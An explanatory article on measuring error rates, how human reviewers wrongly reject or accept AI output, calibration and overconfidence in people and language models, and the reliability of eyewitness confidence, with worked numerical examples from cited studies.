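# Human Error as a Yardstick for AI Error, and Reviewers Who Reject Correct AI Output

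## Error rates, human baselines and the two mistakes a reviewer can make

An AI system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. People use it when deciding whether to give a system a task, but to interpret it they also need to know how often humans err at the same task and how often the reviewers who marked the outputs were mistaken. A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. Psychologists have measured human misjudgement for decades, but research on people checking AI output is newer. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers plant errors and record how reviewers handle them.

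In April 2026, the Euronews story *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reported on a test of chatbots at the early stage of a medical case. About two weeks later, Semafor published a story with the contrasting headline *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The Euronews story was based on *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models but no doctors, so we can't tell from its figures whether a doctor would have failed less often under the same strict marking. The Semafor story was based on *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), which compared a model with two attending physicians on emergency-room cases. Both physicians worked in internal medicine, according to Fortune (2026).

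### The terms

An *error rate* is the share of outputs or judgements that are wrong by a stated standard. A translator who gets 6 sentences wrong out of 200 has an error rate of 3%. The rate depends on the standard used. An answer that gives only the most likely diagnosis would pass with one examiner but fail with another who requires a complete list of possible diagnoses.

*Ground truth* is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores the outputs, and it may be wrong. If a hospital treats the pathologist's report as the truth about a biopsy, it will mark down a program that spots a tumour the pathologist missed. In a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, an *answer key* stands in for the ground truth. It may be a list of reference answers or a set of automatic tests that computer code must pass.

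A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task as the AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists in the relevant subject average about 70% correct, an error rate of about 30%, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). The baseline depends heavily on which group is chosen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Such a sample would presumably score well below 70% on PhD-level questions, so a model that is only middling by specialists' standards would look very good. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* attributes part of the contradiction between headlines comparing AI with people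 to the choice of sample and tasks, and adds that researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students. For that reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

*Confidence* is the level of certainty that a person or system reports, as when a witness says she is 90% certain. *Calibration* is how closely that certainty matches the share of answers that turn out to be right. If a weather forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on fifty days, she is well calibrated if it rains on about 45 of them. If it rains on only 35, she shows *overconfidence*, which is confidence higher than accuracy warrants. Someone can be well calibrated and still have a high error rate. A person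 who says "fifty-fifty" about every yes-or-no question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, with an error rate of 50%.

### Four outcomes of a review

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. She accepts or rejects each one, so every output is either correct and accepted, correct and rejected, wrong and accepted, or wrong and rejected.

| | Output correct (80) | Output wrong (20) |
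|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | 72 | 11 (false acceptances) |
| **Reviewer rejects** | 8 (false rejections) | 9 (errors caught) |

The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that she marks as wrong, 8 / 80 = 10%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that she marks as correct, 11 / 20 = 55%. The remaining 9 / 20 = 45% is her *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that she catches.

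She rejects 9 wrong outputs and 8 correct ones, so she reports an error rate of 17%, when the true rate is 20%. Her estimate is close because the 11 errors she misses lower it and the 8 correct outputs she rejects raise it. But 19 of her 100 verdicts are wrong, and 8 of the 17 outputs she counts as errors are correct. If she had caught 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and still rejected the same 8 correct ones, she would have been a much better reviewer, with 12 wrong verdicts instead of 19, but her estimate would have been slightly worse, at 24%.

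A reviewer's tally doesn't show these error rates, because measuring them requires knowing beforehand which outputs were correct. Experimenters can arrange that. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves, without AI, and made some of them wrong on purpose, using labels from an earlier round of expert annotation as the ground truth. The paper calls the false rejection rate *overcorrection* and the false acceptance rate *undercorrection*.

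One of their results shows why a study should report both rates. Half of the workers could reject a figure by clicking "incorrect", while the other half also had to type in the right value. The second group rejected fewer figures, with fewer false rejections but more false acceptances. Both groups judged nearly the same share of figures correctly (68% against 66%), so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

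Other researchers call rejecting correct AI advice *under-reliance* and accepting wrong advice *over-reliance*, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives these as the usual definitions. The terms can mislead because some studies count only cases where the advice could have changed a person's answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment with teams answering questions alongside AI systems, under-reliance was 3.9% and over-reliance 1.7%. The 1.7% is a share of the cases where the humans started with the right answer. It is not comparable to a false acceptance rate, which is a share of all wrong outputs, including those where the reviewer did not know the answer or had made the same mistake.

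### Why a reviewer rejects a correct output

The reviewer in the table may have rejected the eight correct outputs for different reasons. She may have lacked the knowledge to see that an answer was right, distrusted it because an AI had written it, or had a sound reason, such as a missing source. All of these rejections appear in the same cell, although training would help only with lack of knowledge, and hiding that an AI wrote the answer would help only with distrust.

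Lack of skill shows most clearly in one item from Beck and colleagues' experiment. The figure beside a table from BlackBerry was correct, but to see this a worker had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their purchased electricity in two ways, from the average of the local grid or from their own supply contracts. Only 21% of the workers judged the item correctly, and the rest rejected a right answer. They probably applied a rule they believed in, and the rule was wrong. Distrust of AI can hardly explain the result, since every other table carried the same "according to the AI" and workers judged most of them far better. Guessing also seems unlikely, because it would have put the figure near 50%. Missing knowledge also led workers to accept wrong answers. They caught 82% of planted spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them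 to understand the annotation rules.

The effect of distrust is harder to isolate. Some of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with less favourable attitudes rejected more correct figures but accepted fewer wrong ones, and were more accurate overall. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, found that participants who thought a question too hard for the chatbot were less inclined to agree with its reply. This helped them avoid some wrong answers but also made them miss correct ones, and they were less accurate overall.

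The sceptical workers in Beck and colleagues' study may have done better partly because of its design. Four of the seven figures that counted towards a worker's score were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything unread would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything 43%. Only 20 of the 100 outputs in the table above are wrong, so rejecting everything there would score 20%. Suspicion helps when errors are common, but if a reviewer is just as suspicious of a more reliable system, most of the outputs they reject will be correct.

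A *label effect* is a change in people's verdict on identical content caused by telling them that an AI or a person produced it. The only way to detect one is to show the same content under both labels. Beck and colleagues told every worker that the figures came from an AI, so their experiment cannot show whether the sceptics who rejected more were reacting to that label or would have treated a colleague's figures the same way. A related idea, *algorithm aversion*, is a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. *Automation bias* is the opposite tendency, to accept an automated suggestion without the checking that would have exposed its error.

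Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to put numbers on part of the difference between distrust and lack of skill. They assume that the person has formed an answer of her own before she decides whether to follow the AI, and they define her reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI's answer when it differs from hers. They then compare four scores:

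- R₀, what she would get by always following whichever of the two is better on average;
- R, the best possible score, from a decision-maker who uses all the information in each case;
- Rᵐ, the best possible score for somebody who follows the AI exactly as often as she does, but picks the occasions perfectly;
- B, her actual score.

The gap R − R₀ is the most that consulting both sources can add. Guo and colleagues define two losses as fractions of this gap. The reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), comes from following the AI too rarely or too often. The discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀), comes from following it in the wrong cases.

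In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 and the person in 40, and each case contains enough information to tell which is right. R₀ is then 60 and R is 100. The person sides with the AI only 40 times. If she chose those 40 perfectly, she would take 40 of the AI's right answers and keep all 40 of her own, so Rᵐ is 80. She actually scores 64, because she is right in 32 of the 40 cases where she follows the AI and 32 of the 60 where she does not. Her reliance loss is 20 / 40, or 0.5, which means she lost half of the possible gain by relying on the AI too little overall. Her discrimination loss is 16 / 40, or 0.4, the share she lost by misjudging which of the AI's answers were right.

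A high reliance loss of this sort does not prove prejudice against machines. The reviewer may be overconfident in her own judgment and would have ignored a human adviser just as often. The method also requires her own answer to each question before she sees the AI's, which reviewers seldom write down in ordinary work.

Reviewers also sometimes have a good reason to reject correct output. For example, an AI system might give a lawyer the correct deadline for filing a claim but cite no statute. The lawyer rejects the answer because she cannot rely on it without a source, without claiming that the deadline is wrong. If her review form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", her decision will count as a false rejection. If the office had set the standard as "correct and with a source", the same output would count as wrong, and she would have caught an error.

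The material shown with an answer affects whether people accept it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked AI answers using only a source document with people who also saw either retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking more efficient without harming accuracy, but the explanations made people accept more answers and the passages made them accept fewer. Distrust can also lead people to seek evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, participants who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence, and one of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Such distrust is not a mistake unless the reviewer rejects the answer without checking it.

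Software is a cleaner case because its reviewers are used to giving reasons. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI. Every change in the main analysis had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and so counted as correct on that benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, so an AI label could not have biased them. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human work, METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed.

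Maintainers said they rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which are legitimate reasons for someone who has to live with the code for years. In other cases they said that the change did not fix the problem or broke something else. Where they were right, the output was incorrect and the tests had missed it. But the maintainers were also inconsistent. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had long since adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They worked without their usual automatic checks, which may have made them warier. Even so, reviewers who don't know who wrote a change will sometimes give a respectable reason for rejecting work that their own project has already accepted.

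## Calibration and overconfidence in human judgement

Anyone who checks an AI system's answers also has to decide how far to trust their own judgement. Psychologists have studied this mostly with quizzes, and they find that most people are overconfident on hard questions. Researchers disagree about how much of this overconfidence comes from the people themselves and how much comes from the choice of questions and statistical noise.

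### Measuring calibration

A single answer can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because a person who is 70% sure should be wrong three times in ten. Researchers therefore collect many answers, sort them by stated confidence and work out the share of correct answers at each level. Plotting that share against confidence gives a *calibration curve*, which runs along the diagonal if the person is well calibrated and below it if they are overconfident.

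Many experiments use questions with two options, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. The participant picks one and says how likely it is to be right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Suppose a woman answers 20 such questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Her mean confidence is (5 × 50 + 10 × 80 + 5 × 100) / 20 = 77.5%. She got 14 of the 20 right, or 70%, so she is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points. This understates her miscalibration, because she is underconfident when she guesses and overconfident when she feels sure, and the two partly cancel. The *expected calibration error*, a common measure in research on AI, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy regardless of their direction, weighting each by its number of answers. Hers is (5 × 10 +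 10 × 10 + 5 × 20) / 20 = 12.5 points.

The *Brier score* works on single answers instead of groups:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The woman's five guesses add 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. At 80%, her seven right answers add 7 × 0.04 and her three wrong ones add 3 × 0.64, which together make 2.20. Her one mistake at 100% adds 1. The total is 4.45, and dividing by 20 gives 0.2225.

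*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a survey of the early research, describes how to split this score into three parts. The first depends only on how much she knows, and equals her accuracy times her error rate, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Her miscalibration adds 0.0175. The third part lowers the score by 0.005 because her confidence slightly separates her right answers from her wrong ones. If she had said "70%" to every question, she would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21, slightly better than she did. But her confidence would not have helped anyone decide which of her answers to check.

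Twenty answers are far too few to judge how well calibrated a person is. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated someone who says 80% when she should say 70%, and 20% when she should say 35%. Their preliminary results suggested that she could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a test of 100 questions.

### The hard-easy effect

In one experiment in the survey, 40 members of the armed forces studying at the US Defense Intelligence School answered 50 general-knowledge questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. They were substantially overconfident. Lichtenstein found much the same calibration curve among 19 employees of her research institute, and other researchers found it among British undergraduates.

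The gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how hard the questions are. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's own experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two rose and fell together (the correlation was 0.91), so people noticed when questions were harder but adjusted their confidence too little. As a result, they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. At the hard end, participants tried to tell whether European or Asian children had drawn some sketches, and whether certain stocks would rise or fall. Their accuracy was close to chance, and it was no higher when they felt sure.

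In their one test of whether expertise improves calibration, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects. The students got 76% right on each set and were no better calibrated on psychology than on the other subjects.

### Ranges that miss the truth

Researchers can also ask for a range. Participants estimate a quantity, such as a country's population, by giving a low figure and a high figure. They think there is only a 1% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 1% chance that it is above the high one. The truth should fall outside this 98% range 2% of the time. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa put such questions to Harvard Business School students who had studied decision analysis, it fell outside 46% of the time. In most of the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, the rate was between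 20% and 50%. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time do so as little as 50% of the time.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain this. In another experiment, 31 people estimated quantities such as the future level of the consumer price index, with years of past figures in front of them. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past figures as their range.

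The way the researcher asks matters a great deal, though. In a small study by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, people who had to name the ends of the range missed the truth 34% of the time. The figure was 5% for people who instead gave probabilities for values the researchers had chosen, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people. At least some of the error seems to come from the difficulty of turning vague doubt into two numbers.

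### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that researchers had used one word for three different things:

- *Overestimation* is thinking that you did better than you did. A student believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three.
- *Overplacement* is ranking yourself too high. She believes she came top when half the class beat her.
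- *Overprecision* is being too sure of what you believe, as with ranges that are too narrow.

By their count, about 64% of empirical studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. Asking people how sure they are of each answer, as in the absinthe question, can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of an answer also overestimates her chance of being right.

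Moore and Healy had 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 quizzes of ten questions each and estimate the probability of every possible score. On easy quizzes, the participants averaged 8.86 correct answers and thought they had 8.64. On hard quizzes, they averaged 0.71 and thought they had 1.50. On medium quizzes, their estimates were almost exactly right. On average, they overestimated their scores only on the hard quizzes.

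Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity. After a quiz, a person has an expectation from before she started and a rough impression of how it went, and a sensible estimate lies between them:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, has the correct impression that she got about 1, and sets w at 0.2. She will estimate 1.8, which is too high. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 3, and she concludes that she did worse than them. Moore and Healy report this pattern on hard tasks, where people overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low, and the opposite on easy tasks. In an earlier experiment they cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in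 a quiz on native Amazon plants.

Moore and Healy's theory explains little about overprecision, which also seems to be the most persistent of the three types of overconfidence. Some ways of asking questions reduce it, but Moore and Healy found none that produced underprecision instead.

### Tricky questions and noise

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued in 1991 that much of the apparent overconfidence comes from how researchers choose quiz questions, and Peter Juslin made a similar argument. People answer unfamiliar questions with rules of thumb that usually work. Suppose a man assumes that a country's best-known city is its capital, and this is true of 80% of countries. If he is 80% sure of each answer, he is perfectly calibrated across all countries. But quiz writers prefer surprising answers, so they ask about Australia, Turkey and Brazil. If half of their questions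 are exceptions to his rule, he will score 50% and look overconfident by 30 percentage points. On this view, researchers can avoid the problem by drawing questions at random from a subject that people know.

Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that good calibration is impossible on "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and recommended using many questions. But using many questions helps little if the quiz's author chose them all for being surprising.

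Moore and Healy accept that overconfidence shrinks when researchers choose questions at random, but they explain it differently. A random draw brings in more easy questions, on which people tend to be underconfident, so the average gap would shrink even if nobody had become a better judge of their own knowledge. Both accounts predict the same result, so it is hard to choose between them on this evidence.

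Ido Erev and colleagues argued in 1994 that random noise in people's confidence can make them look overconfident even when their sense of their chances is right on average. Some answers marked 100% will have deserved only 90%, and no answer can deserve more than 100% to offset them, so accuracy in that group falls below 100%. At the 50% end of the scale, the reverse happens and people look underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, call this kind of statistical artefact the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect.

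These objections seriously weaken the claim that people are overconfident in general. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on a hard quiz is weak evidence of how the same people would do on ordinary questions. The objections do less to explain why participants' ranges missed the price index, since those participants had the relevant history in front of them. They also make little difference to someone who has to rely on another person's certainty. If a reviewer is right only 80% of the time when she says she is certain, an employer who takes her at her word will trust her too much, whatever the cause of her overconfidence.

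### Forecasters and feedback

Weather forecasters show that people can be well calibrated. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, published results for 1,951 predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. The ones he thought almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and the ones he marked "doubtful" 78.7%. In the late 1960s the US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide. For the period immediately ahead, the stated probabilities were off by an average of only 3 percentage points. In two other experiments, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature. The actual high should have fallen outside their ranges 25% of the time, and it did so 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other.

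Weather forecasters have not always been well calibrated. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City predicted rain too often, perhaps because people complain less about carrying an unneeded umbrella than about getting wet. Forecasters later improved, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed partly to their years of practice with probabilities.

Political forecasts can be well calibrated too, even without that practice. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli university students how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The students weren't foreign-affairs experts and had no training in probability, yet their calibration curve was very close to the diagonal, apart from a dip at 70% and errors at both extremes. This puzzled Lichtenstein and colleagues. One possible reason, following Gigerenzer's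 argument, is that nobody knew the outcomes yet, so nobody could have picked the questions for their surprising answers.

Frequent feedback is an obvious explanation for the forecasters' success, since they face similar questions every day and learn the answers soon afterwards. Experiments give this explanation some support. Adams and Adams showed 14 people their own calibration curves after each of five sessions of judging word pairs, and their calibration error fell by an average of 48%. It rose by 36% in a comparison group of six people who got no such feedback. But learning the outcomes may not be enough. One expert predicted attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year and learned the true figure each time, but any improvement came in the first few days.

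Training can reduce overconfidence by making people more accurate or by making them less confident, depending on what it teaches. Stuart Oskamp had undergraduates look at personality-test profiles and say whether each came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. He taught some of them rules for telling the two apart, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. He showed others how well calibrated they were, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

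Calibration training also transfers poorly. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found modest transfer to several related tasks and none to two others. About a third of their participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. An employer who wants well-calibrated reviewers of AI output would therefore do best to train and test them on the kind of output they will check.

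### Language models and people on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, put the same kind of yes-or-no questions to people and to five language models. A program generated the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, so that the models would have to reason rather than recall an answer. Each model answered 10,000 questions. The human participants, recruited online, each answered ten from a subset of 2,000.

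| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so a difference in difficulty can't easily explain why people were so much less overconfident. When they were completely certain, 81% of their answers were correct, little better than those two models. The difference appeared at lower confidence, where people's accuracy fell by about 5 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, while that of GPT-4o and o1 fell by more than 25. People also said "50:50" for nearly 35% of their answers, and got 54% of those right.

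The questions may have been unfair to the models. The program that generated them came from earlier work on detecting when models state falsehoods, and GPT-3.5 did worse on them than a coin toss. Gigerenzer's objection to quizzes that mislead people could apply to the models too, and they might be less overconfident on everyday questions.

Michael and colleagues used a wider mix of questions but no human participants. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. As with people, overconfidence was large on hard tests, and most of the models were underconfident on easy ones.

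To rule out tricky questions as the cause, they also wrote a test whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, compared with a true figure of 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, it was 80.5%, compared with 92.0%. The hard-easy effect can therefore arise without anyone choosing deceptive questions, at least in language models.

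The average hides a large difference between the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other six. On the life-expectancy test, the reasoning models' mean confidence (53.5%) nearly matched their mean score (54.2%). The other six had a mean confidence of 66.5% and a mean score of 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 was the most overconfident, with 79.8% confidence and a score of 53.0%. The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

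A model's confidence in its own work is weak evidence that the work is right, because that confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and found that the models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. When they told a model to answer as an expert or as a layman, its confidence shifted to fit the stereotype while its accuracy stayed the same. Asking for the confidence first, and for the answer in a separate step, made the models less overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in their own answers than in answers from the user, largely regardless of which are correct. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer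 came from the user, but as high as 60% when it was the model's own.

People who use these systems add a further error when they guess how reliable an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading the models' standard explanations. People's calibration error was much higher than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

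Telling users how confident a model is may make them more overconfident if the model itself is overconfident. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people answer a question, showed some of them an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and then let them revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by roughly 6 to 7 points. It also raised people's overconfidence by 4.2 points, from about 4 points. When the researchers also displayed the model's confidence, accuracy improved no further, but overconfidence rose by 7.6 points.

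Nearly all of these changes came from people who were unsure at first. Those with above-average confidence in their first answer became neither more accurate nor more overconfident after seeing the model's answer. Some of them must have been wrong, and the model's correct answers seem to have done little to change their minds.

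## How far an eyewitness's confidence can be trusted

Jurors give a lot of weight to how sure a witness sounds. *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* (2026) reports that Cutler, Penrod and Stuve studied ten factors that affect the accuracy of identifications, and that only the witness's confidence consistently changed how accurate mock jurors thought she was. For decades, many researchers told courts that jurors were wrong to rely on confidence. Some now argue that it is good evidence if police record it at the right moment, but researchers disagree about how far this is true.

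### Lineups and fillers

Police often test a witness's memory with a *lineup* of photographs or people. It includes one suspect and, usually, at least five *fillers*, people who resemble the suspect but whom the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or say that the culprit isn't there.

In a real case, nobody can be certain that the suspect is guilty, so researchers can't tell whether a witness who picks the suspect is right. But they know that a witness who picks a filler, a lineup member known to be innocent, is wrong. Fillers also protect innocent suspects, because a witness who guesses in a fair lineup of one suspect and five fillers will pick a filler five times out of six.

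Witnesses often pick fillers, the people in a lineup whom the police know to be innocent. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) gives the results of 348 lineups that the Houston Police Department ran in robbery cases. Witnesses picked the suspect in 114 of them (33%), a filler in 104 (30%) and nobody in 130 (37%), so almost half of those who picked someone picked a filler. In another American field trial, witnesses picked a filler in 75 of 494 lineups (15%). Across field studies, about a third of the witnesses who pick someone pick a filler.

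These figures understate witnesses' errors, since they leave out anyone who picked an innocent suspect or failed to recognise the culprit. Police files can also omit mistakes. In a 2014 experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, people running a lineup recorded every pick when they didn't know who the suspect was, but often left out filler picks when they knew.

When researchers stage a crime, they know who did it, so they can count every kind of error. A review by Clark and colleagues found that in a typical experiment, witnesses pick the culprit from about 46% of the lineups that include him and correctly pick nobody from about 52% of those that don't. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as a benchmark for its own study.

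### DNA exonerations

The best-known figures on eyewitness error come from wrongful convictions. Wixted and Wells (2017) report in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that DNA tests had overturned 349 convictions since 1989, and that mistaken identification played a role in over 70% of them, far more than any other cause. NIJ Journal's *To Err Is Human* (2012) put the share at 75%.

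Both figures come only from cases in which the courts had convicted an innocent person, so neither is an error rate. To know how often witnesses are wrong, we would also need to count the identifications that were right. Seventy per cent of 349 is about 244 cases. If those came from 500 identifications in total, witnesses would have been wrong 49% of the time, but if they came from 50,000, the figure would be 0.5%. The cases are also unusual, since DNA can clear someone only if the culprit left biological material and somebody kept it.

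### How memories and confidence change

People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, using what they know and what they have heard since, so a memory can feel vivid and still be wrong. On the morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students to write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, the researchers asked 44 of the students again and scored the new accounts against the old ones on a scale from 0 to 7. The average score was 2.95, and 11 students scored zero, yet the average confidence of all 44 was 4.17 out of 5.

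Misleading information can also enter a memory after the event. In a 1978 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, students watched slides of an accident in which a car stopped at a road sign. A later question mentioned either the correct sign or a different one. When the students chose between two slides, 75% of those whose question mentioned the correct sign picked the right slide. Only 41% of those whose question mentioned the wrong sign did so, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

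A single word in a question can change what people later report seeing. In 1974, Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of the students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with the verb "hit". The remaining 50 got no question about speed. A week later, the researchers asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third.

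Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that results like those with the road sign don't prove that the original memory had changed. A student who never noticed the sign could have based an answer only on the question. The objection matters for theories of memory, but the student would give the same wrong answer in court whether the memory had changed or had never formed.

A witness's confidence can rise even when her memory stays the same. If an officer tells a witness who picked the wrong person, "Good, you identified the suspect", her confidence rises by about one standard deviation, according to a 2014 meta-analysis that Wixted and Wells cite. The effect is smaller for witnesses who were right, so the comment makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy. It also changes witnesses' memory of how confident they were before they heard it. Most witnesses deny that the comment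 influenced them, but it affects them as much as it affects those who admit it did.

The officer running a lineup may give the witness feedback without noticing. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) had volunteers run lineups from a script and led some of them to believe that the culprit stood in a certain position, though he was not in any of the lineups. Witnesses who picked the person in that position were much more confident when the volunteer expected that choice, yet every volunteer denied giving feedback and 95% of the witnesses said they had received none.

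In 1985, a jury convicted Ronald Cotton of raping Jennifer Thompson, largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When Thompson first identified Cotton, she looked at photographs for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy". Everyone in the set was a suspect, so the police could not have recognised a mistaken choice. She was certain by the trial, after encouragement from the police. In 2000, she wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first saw his photograph.

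### The dispute over confidence

Early experiments found almost no correlation between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy, with coefficients mostly between 0 and 0.20. In 1995, Sporer and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.41 for witnesses who had identified someone. Courts mostly heard about the weaker correlations. Georgia's Supreme Court advised judges in 2005 to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, and Connecticut's Supreme Court described the relationship in 2012 as "at best a weak correlation".

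Peter Juslin and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that confidence can match accuracy perfectly even when the correlation between them is low. Suppose 100 witnesses say they are 80% sure and 80 of them are right, while another 100 say they are 70% sure and 70 are right. Both groups are perfectly calibrated, but the correlation across all 200 witnesses is only 0.12 because the groups differ so little in confidence and accuracy. If the groups had said 95% and 55%, and had been right that often, the correlation would have been 0.46.

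Wixted and Wells also changed which choices count. Police don't charge fillers, so a jury wants to know how often a witness who picked the *suspect* is right:

accuracy of suspect picks = guilty suspects picked / (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

Most experiments don't name an innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells estimated how often witnesses would pick one by dividing the number of picks from lineups without the culprit by the number of people in the lineup. Across 15 experiments, picks of a suspect were right 97.1% of the time when witnesses were 90–100% sure, and 63.7% of the time when they were 0–20% sure.

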